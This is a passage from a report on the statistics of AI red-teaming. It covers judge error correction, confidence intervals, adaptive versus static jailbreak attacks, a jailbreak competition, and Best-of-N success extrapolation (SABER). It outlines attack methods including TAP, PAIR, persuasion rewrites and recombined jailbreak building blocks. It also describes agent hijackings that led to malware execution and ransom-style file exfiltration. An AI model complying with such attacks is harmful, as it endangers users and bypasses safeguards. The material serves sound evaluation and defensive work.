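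At low success rates the correction is very sensitive to the FPR. If the tester assumes an FPR of 0.04 when it is really 0.05, the same reported rate gives (0.0585 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 2.2%, more than double the true rate. With an assumed FPR of 0.06, the corrected rate is negative. It is hard to know the FPR this precisely. If people label 500 attacks as failures and the judge counted 25 of them as successes, the plausible range for the FPR is about 3% to 7%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the tester is then dividing by a number near zero.

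On a sample of 921 labelled items, altered with the MLCommons benchmark's attack tactics, the benchmark's judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues had tried four other judges. One missed 84.8% of unsafe responses but wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe ones, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. They preferred a judge that errs on the side of caution, and accept that its error rates are too high for a final version.

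Under attack, the judge labelled about 40% of responses unsafe. With a TPR of 0.829 and an FPR of 0.297, the formula gives a true rate of about 19%. For the plain requests, the judge labelled 20% of responses unsafe, and the formula gives an impossible minus 18%. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses should flag at least 29.7% of all responses, so its FPR must be lower on ordinary responses than on the attacked sample. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which cancels out judge errors only if the judge makes them equally often on both.

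Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can distort a comparison when its error rates differ between systems. In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each system correctly. On one system, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected reported rate is 46%. On the other, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the expected reported rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Testers should therefore measure a judge's error rates separately for each system they compare and, where attack methods differ a lot, for each method.

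### How reliable current judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, compared automated judges with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes, depending on the model, and 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were real successes.

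Gao recommends correcting success rates for precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This works only if precision is measured on a sample with about the same success rate as the test. The judge in the worked example has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Its precision is 95% when half of all attacks succeed and 15% when 1% do. The TPR and FPR are safer to reuse for another test, although they can also change with the system and the attack.

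False alarms also add up when a tester counts a goal as achieved if any try succeeds. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed tries as successes, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success on a goal is 40% after ten failed tries and over 99% after 100. This may help explain why *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge errors accounted for some of the reported strength of Best-of-N, a method that keeps trying random variations. The paper checked AI judges against human labels under attack conditions and found that on average they did no better than chance.

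Commercial and open-source scanning tools have the same weakness. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested Garak, a popular open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack automatically. Most of Garak's built-in judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, kept the responses, and had an AI judge score them again. The AI judge disagreed with Garak's judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

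Erez and colleagues used a second AI model as a verifier to find out which judge was right. The verifier agreed with the scanner's own judges 72% of the time and with the AI judge 89%, although the scanner's judges did better in four categories. The verifier also agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but the human was the paper's first author, so this check was fairly limited.

Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated this margin from how often the AI judge and the verifier disagreed, and did not observe a rate change that large. Two judges can disagree on many responses and still produce similar rates if their errors cancel out. The disagreement is still a good reason to distrust a scanner's unverified score. Using the AI judge for every category is a cheap way to reduce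 the disagreement, and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

### Five judges and three Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) used five judges to try to reduce its dependence on any single one. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) announced the study, which covered two models when it came out on 15 June 2026. The revised version, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covers three models from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

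The study used four families of attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. In TAP and PAIR, which are adaptive, an attacking AI model revises its requests in response to the target's answers. PAP rewrites each request once in a more persuasive form. H4RM3L is static and applies six fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play templates, without reacting to the target.

During the attacks, a scoring model flagged possible successes. Five models from five companies then judged each flagged response, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of them labeled the response harmful. Of 6,840 flagged responses, GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. A study using only Gemini as its judge would have reported less than a third as many successes as one using only GPT-6 Astra Pro.

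| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (adaptive, some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L (static) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Adaptive attacks worked far better than static ones, but the table exaggerates the difference. Franco counts a whole TAP search, with its many requests, as one attempt per goal, but counts each of H4RM3L's six transformations as a separate attempt. Against Opus 4.8, the static attacks succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts. If those successes fell on 80 different goals, they reached 1.0% of the 7,826 goals. TAP's success rate per goal would then be about eight times that of the static attacks, compared with fifty times in the table. Even so, a tester who ran only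 static attacks would have missed most of the weaknesses in these models.

The ranking of the models is less certain. Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate no matter how many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 had the highest when at least three had to agree, but Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two were enough. Franco kept every judge's verdict, so readers can check this. The study also switched to a newer version of Qwen as the attacking model between its two rounds, which may have made Fable 5.1 look more vulnerable than it is.

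Some of Fable 5's advantage came from empty responses. It gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the success rates were much closer: 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Among the answered PAP attempts, the rates still differed, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% respectively. An agency that cares only whether a model produces harmful material should use the rates for all attempts, since an empty response does no harm. The rates among answered attempts are more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model resisted the attacks.

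A panel of judges reduces false alarms, but this one could not catch successes that the scoring model had missed. Franco therefore treats the rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable only if the panel makes few false alarms, and nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones on a large scale. In a small manual sample, about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal or warning and then gave the harmful content, so people who check a judge's verdicts need to read the whole response.

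### Uncertainty from a limited number of attempts

Even with a perfect judge, a repeat of the test on other goals of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval expresses this sampling error. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* from *n* independent attempts, a common approximation is

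*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

TAP succeeded on 8.52% of 7,826 goals against Opus 4.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.9% to 9.1%. For Fable 5.1, the interval is 8.1% to 9.4%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the TAP results give no good reason to call either model safer. Smaller tests produce much wider intervals. For five successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson method, which is more accurate than the simple formula at low rates, gives an interval of about 2% to 11%.

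These intervals account only for sampling error. In a study as large as Franco's, the choice of judge can change the rate far more than chance does.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and in a benchmark they often aren't. AgentDojo's 629 cases use only 27 attacker goals, so each goal appears about 23 times on average. If an agent readily forwards a link for an attacker but never books a hotel, results for the same goal will be similar, which statisticians call clustering, and the test will provide much less information than 629 independent cases would.

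With equal clusters of *m* attempts, the effective number of attempts is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. If *r* were 0.3, AgentDojo's 629 cases would be worth about 82 independent ones. A success rate of 25% would then have a margin of about 9 percentage points either way, where the simple formula gives about 3. A tester can avoid guessing *r* by resampling whole goals: draw 27 goals at random from the 27, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. The user tasks repeat across cases too, so even this may understate the uncertainty. More attempts on the same goals help only a little, and a tester with money to spend should usually write new goals.

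### No successes at all

If none of the attempts succeeds, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the highest true rate at which a run of failures would still be plausible. With a true rate *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

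If 200 attempts produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. This applies to results like the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but only if the attempts were independent. For small tests, the exact calculation is better than the shortcut of dividing three by the number of attempts. The hotel goal in AgentDojo failed with all 20 user tasks, so its true success rate could be as high as 14%.

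To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs about 4,750 in total.

A judge that misses successes weakens the claim further, because the rule then limits only the rate of successes that the judge catches. With Gao's worst chat model, which caught 6% of real successes, the true rate could still be about 25% after 200 attempts with no reported successes. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would produce about 150 false alarms in 3,000 failed attacks, and people would have to read all 150 responses before the tester could say that no attack had succeeded. Because this judge also misses 10% of successes, the tester would need about 3,300 attempts to support the claim.

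## Testing against attackers who adapt

Even 3,000 failed attempts put an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks like the ones the tester sent. Most benchmarks use static attacks, which the tester replays unchanged against every system. A determined attacker whose message fails will write a different one. In an adaptive attack, a person or program does the same.

Static attacks also become less effective over time, because developers can block published attacks or train new models to resist them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do badly for this reason and adapted them before testing. A low success rate for old attacks may mean that the developer has fixed the underlying weakness, or only that the model now resists those particular texts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves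 Second*, tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI gave an early demonstration in January 2025. It tested agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then red-teamed this model to develop attacks specific to it, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

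CAISI randomly split the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite into two parts. The team developed its attacks on one part and measured their success on the other, the held-out tasks. Without this split, the attacks might have exploited quirks of the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, which the team had not designed them for. Real attackers may therefore succeed without detailed knowledge of their target's environment.

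The 81% comes from the best of the new attacks, so luck may have raised it slightly, but luck is unlikely to explain an increase of 70 percentage points. A buyer who had read only the static results would have concluded that the model was much harder to hijack than its predecessor.

CAISI also tested what an attacker gains just by repeating the same attacks. On five other attack tasks, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. In these tests the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker launch further attacks from the user's computer. It was much less likely to complete a task that involved emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand, because that attack fails if the agent stops at any step.

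### Automated attackers and expert teams

Automated attackers are the easiest to run under equal conditions because programs such as PAIR and TAP can conduct the same kind of search against every system. Both did far better than static attacks in Franco's study of Claude models. But such programs usually apply one general method to all targets, while a person can study a particular safeguard and design an attack around it.

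Human judgement can make a large difference even when attackers use the same materials. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and recombined them to attack four leading models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations assembled by experts, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46.2% were for Gemini. The experts concentrated on a few effective building blocks and mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found.

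Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target, leaving them for a later version. AISI's experts do adapt their attacks, and they found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. This is according to Penligent, a security vendor, which cites OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model). OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, and AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's result is compatible with AISI's, because it is good evidence that simple recombinations of public techniques don't work on the released model but weak evidence about what an expert team could do.

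Expert teams often get much more access than an outsider. For a test of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the team could test components separately. The team included specialists in both biosecurity and attacks on AI. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer to find weaknesses.

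### An open competition

A competition has many more attackers than an expert team. Dziemian and colleagues describe one with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. Participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios that involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer. The published results leave out the first four scenarios, which formed a preliminary round.

Both of the contest's overall success rates, 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of judged attempts, are flawed. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so the 12.8% depends partly on how well they recognised their own successes. The 3.2% is less flawed, though successful attempts that nobody submitted count as failures.

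Participants broke every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) after about 12,000 attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in all 37 scenarios after about 19,600 attempts. For a company worried about a large group of persistent attackers, the 35% is more relevant than the 0.5%.

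Participants put in uneven amounts of effort, and a few had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these groups each came from a single participant. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. With a different set of participants, the success rates could have been noticeably lower or higher. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because between 130 and 160 people attacked most models and the order stayed largely the same throughout the contest.

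Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because participants knew details that a real attacker would have to find out, such as an email's ID number. The organisers also asked some vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen for attacks. The rates therefore don't measure how often attacks succeed in the real world.

"Upper bound" is a fair description of the attackers' access, but the contest limited them in other ways. They could not continue a conversation with an agent that had resisted, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. When the organisers later repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so some of the attacks that failed in the contest would presumably have worked on a second try.

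After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, in effect turning adaptive attacks into a static test. The attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B had a 0% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, so a static benchmark built from them would have made Claude Opus 4.5 look invulnerable, even though participants had broken it in 13 scenarios. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. CAISI, which helped to analyse the contest, also notes that attacks transferred well from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way around. Testers who have to use static attacks should therefore collect them from the most robust models available.

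Replays can also favour a model that was not in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was added only for the replay, and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues may be right that this shows a substantial improvement, but the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

The same contest can also produce very different success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, and just over 3% of the attacks succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and success rates on it were close to 100% for every agent they tested.

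### Skill, money and reproducibility

Static tests are easier to reproduce than adaptive ones, because another laboratory can rerun a static test and expect a similar result. The result of an adaptive test depends on who attacked, for how long and with how much money. If a strong team tests one model and a weak team tests another, the second model will look safer than it is. Nasr and colleagues, who argue for adaptive testing, acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive and that human testers differ in skill.

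How serious the objection is depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to show that a defence can fail, a team can give its successful attack to another tester, who can rerun it without the skill to invent it. The objection is much stronger when an agency wants to rank two products or check one against a legal limit, because differences in the attackers' effort then directly affect the figure. Even so, going back to static tests would be a poor solution, since CAISI's 11% was easy to reproduce but a bad guide to what a capable attacker could achieve.

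Testers can make adaptive results more comparable by allowing the same number of people, hours and attempts, and the same access, for each system. For automated attacks, they can also measure computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the amount of computation needed to break a system. They count the arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of its goals.

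Their results show that attacks with similar success rates can require very different amounts of computation. Against the untuned base version of Tulu 3, a model with eight billion parameters, three kinds of attack all succeeded on practically every goal within ten steps. But to reach a 50% success rate, GCG, which optimises a string of characters, needed more than six times as much computation as an attack that used ready-made templates.

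Even with equal budgets, testers still have to choose which attacks to use. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training reduced PAIR's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only one of these attacks would reach the wrong conclusion about the training's effect on the other, so testers should spend part of a fixed budget on trying different methods. Comparisons of computation also work best between models of the same size, because the count includes the target model's own computation, and a larger model uses more for every word.

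Held-out tasks help with reproducibility as well as overfitting. After a team finishes developing its attacks, other testers can run them on the same held-out tasks to check the reported rate, though they can't repeat the team's search exactly. The attacks become static once the team stops revising them, so CAISI's design would need new attacks for each new model.

Organisers can also repeat the contest, since the results of any one contest depend on who entered. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly rounds with new scenarios and current models, and would like to run each attack several times. But if the participants, scenarios and models all change, a lower attack success rate in the next round won't show that models have improved. Organisers could include one older model in every round. If the rate for that model also fell, the attackers had probably become weaker or the scenarios harder.

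### Effort to the first success

Testers can also report how much effort the attackers needed. Suppose they allow up to ten tries at each of 100 goals, and attackers stop working on a goal once they achieve it. Attackers achieve only 50 goals on each system, but each success comes on the first try against system A and on the tenth against system B.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
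| Goals achieved within ten tries | 50% | 50% |
| Goals not yet achieved after five tries | 50% | 100% |
| Average tries spent per goal | 5.5 | 10 |
| Tries spent per success | 11 | 20 |

The success rate is the same for both systems, but the other rows show that system B takes more work to break. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the kind of measure in the second row. It treats the search for a jailbreak as a problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live, and tracks the share of goals that have withstood each successive strategy. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the average in the third row and counts a failed goal as having used the full budget. Dividing that average by the success rate gives the last row, the cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) uses this measure and compares it with the figure for the same model without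 defences.

These figures still depend on the attempt budget. If the testers allowed 100 tries on system A and achieved no further goals, the number of tries per success would rise from 11 to 101, even though the system had not changed. Testers should therefore use the same budget for every system and report it with the result.

When the attackers are human experts, the natural measure is how long they need to succeed. By the time UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so counting the systems it had broken would not distinguish them. The report instead compares two models, released six months apart, by how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. For the later model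 it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

Each of these times comes from a single search, which is very little evidence. If both models were equally hard to break and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. UK AISI also chose this pair as an example from a larger set of tests. The later model required a new attack, which is better evidence of progress than the ratio. If AISI's experts had become more skilled in the meantime, the ratio would understate the progress.

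The time needed for a jailbreak also varies with the type of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts about five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer's best figure can be a poor guide to the rest of its safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. This figure is not comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, and OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards.

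FAR.AI expresses effort in dollars. With its toolkit and random search, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI calculated a statistical lower limit of more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that these amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, and are not market prices. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high ones. Someone with a similar toolkit could expect to break Grok 4.5 for about $58, but an expert who adapts to the target might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than $14,000.

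## Extrapolating from a small test to many attempts

An attacker with a simple program can make far more attempts than most testers do. Much of this research uses a set of 159 HarmBench requests. Trying each one 1,000 times produces 159,000 responses, and a judge has to check them all. Researchers therefore run perhaps 100 attempts per request and use the results to estimate the success rate for 1,000 or 10,000. The estimate can be accurate to within a few percentage points, as long as the attacker keeps using the tester's method.

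### Two simple formulas that err in opposite directions

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gives the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts at a single goal, if every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding. If a tester uses the average success rate across a set of goals as *p*, the formula gives too high a figure, as it did for CAISI's 25 attempts, because the later successes have to come from the harder goals.

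A tester can instead measure each goal's success rate, apply the formula to each goal and average the results. This usually gives too low a figure. If all 100 attempts at a goal fail, its measured rate is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts. But if the true chance is 1 in 500 per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula with the average rate is correct when every attempt goes to a new, randomly chosen goal. A provider can use it to estimate the chance that at least one of the next 100 such attacks will succeed. An official who wants to know what share of goals a persistent attacker would achieve needs another method.

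### Power laws from repeated attempts

Researchers first studied repeated attempts on useful tasks. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix real software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, and across several kinds of task the growth often followed a regular curve. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found a similar curve for jailbreaks. If ASR@*N* is the share of goals achieved within *N* attempts, then

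−log(ASR@*N*) ≈ *c* × *N*^(−*d*),

where *c* and *d* are constants that differ between models. This is a power law, which becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so anyone can extend it. Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 for text, and after 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended up with a high success rate.

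Under a power law, the failure rate falls surprisingly slowly. If an attacker has a 1% chance per attempt of achieving a single goal, every further 100 attempts cut the probability that they still haven't succeeded by 63%. Under a power law, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts to get the same proportional cut again. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed that the probability of failure on each goal falls exponentially. But some goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and after many attempts these are the only ones left, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. They also proved that a power law appears only if there are enough such goals, with their chances of success distributed in a particular way near zero.

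Their explanation also accounts for an exception, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Extending a straight line is still a poor way to forecast. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that the points on the line all come from the same attempts and that some are much less certain than others, whereas ordinary line fitting assumes the points are independent and equally certain. With little data, some of the lines predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how difficulty varies across the goals and calculating the curve from that.

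### How SABER works

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to jailbreaks in a method called SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"). They assume that success chances across goals follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on its two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A smaller *a* means that more goals are very hard, with success chances close to zero.

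With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. But about 30% of the goals have a chance below 1%, and about 12% have one below 0.1%.

To estimate *a* and *b*, the tester makes *n* attempts at each goal and counts the successes, *k*. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of seeing *k* successes on a goal is

Pr(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*),

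where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n* and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. A computer then searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the whole set of counts most probable. This treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as one with a small chance, rather than a chance of exactly zero.

A goal with chance *p* survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals still standing, and for large *N* the result simplifies to

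ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example, the term in square brackets is 1.69. After 1,000 attempts, *N*^(−*a*) is 0.063, so about 11% of goals are still standing and the attacker has achieved 89%. The approximation fails at a single attempt, where the tester should use *a*/(*a* + *b*) instead. The table uses the exact average.

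| Attempts per goal | Beta distribution, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4 | Simple formula with the 9% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

Applying the simple formula to each goal separately would produce a different error. In a test with 100 attempts per goal, about 26% of the goals would have no successes. The tester would then predict a success rate of 74% for 1,000 attempts and for any larger number.

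Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version of SABER. The test has already measured ASR@*n*, so they start from that figure and use the Beta distribution only for the growth beyond it:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

In the example, 26% of goals have resisted all of the first 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies this share by (100/1,000)^0.4, which is 0.40, and leaves about 10.5%. Every further tenfold increase leaves 40% of the remaining goals unachieved. The anchored version needs only *a*, and the measured starting point corrects part of the error if the goals don't quite follow a Beta distribution.

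### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with two AI judges, for 12 combinations in all. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to establish the true curves, then gave SABER 100 attempts per request. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

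The baseline applied the formula to each goal separately, so it could not predict a success on any goal where the first 100 attempts had all failed. This baseline is weak, so the 1.66 is more informative than the size of the improvement over it. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, and the predictions were fairly good in the other three.

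The choice of judge affected the results more than the forecasting error did. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. SABER predicts the rate a particular judge would report after more attempts, so if that judge wrongly flags harmless responses, the prediction will include those errors.

The tests also gave another example of one attack overtaking another as the number of attempts increases. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings of text that weaken a target's refusals, beat random changes to the letters of a request when each had one attempt at GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The fitted distributions suggest this happened because ADV-LLM left more goals with a chance of success close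 to zero, even though its average chance per attempt was higher (about 27% compared with 15%). A tester who compares attacks using one attempt each may therefore choose the less effective one for a test with many attempts.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would reach 95% after 466 attempts, and it took 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 320 and 223. These errors are proportionally larger than the errors in the success rate because the curve is nearly flat by then, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the number of attempts.

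SABER's estimates also usually improve more from testing new goals than from making extra attempts at the same ones. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of *a* was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals. Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving extra attempts to the goals with the fewest successes, since easy goals provide little information about the far end of the curve. This clearly helped on simulated data, but on real data they found it hard to separate its effect from that of better curve fitting.

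### Where the Beta distribution breaks down

Under a Beta distribution, every goal is eventually achieved with enough attempts. On a real system, some goals may be impossible to achieve, for instance because a filter blocks every response on a topic. Feng and colleagues show how to add a share of unbreakable goals to the model. If that share is 10%, the predicted success rate levels off at 90%, whereas in the ordinary version of SABER it keeps rising towards 100%. With 100 attempts per goal, a tester can't easily tell an unbreakable goal from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, so they need some other reason, such as knowledge of the filter, to assume that unbreakable goals exist.

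Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found an error in the other direction. He fitted SABER and a model of his own to results for 100 random variations of each of 400 requests, with 300 responses to every variation. He then compared their predictions with actual results for up to 10,000 variations, with one response to each. The targets were two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. SABER's estimate of the share of requests for which no attack had yet succeeded was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for one target and about 2 for the other. Biroli's model was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both, though it has five parameters and SABER has two.

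SABER assumes that *a* stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. In Biroli's data, the corresponding exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A value fitted to the early attempts would then be too small for the later ones, and the predicted success rate would be too low. This is consistent with the tests by Feng and colleagues, in which SABER tended to underestimate the success rate.

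A factor-of-two error in the share of goals that attacks fail to achieve often has little effect on the estimated success rate. If the true share is 1% and SABER predicts 2%, the success rate is off by only one percentage point. The error matters to anyone who relies on attacks failing on those last few goals, such as a developer who has put the most dangerous requests behind the strongest safeguards.

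A small set of goals also makes the far end of the curve depend on only a few of them. Once an attacker has achieved 95% of 159 goals, the rest of the curve depends on the remaining eight. Biroli found that the single hardest request eventually determined the whole curve, after only about 100 attempts for one model and judge. A different set of requests would have a different hardest one, so a forecast this far out depends more on the test set than on the model.

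Biroli also checked the judges. On the same responses, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. When people read a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. His model extrapolated well with either judge, but it predicted very different levels for each. Accurate extrapolation therefore doesn't show that the extrapolated figure measures real harm.

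### Forecasting the worst of many queries

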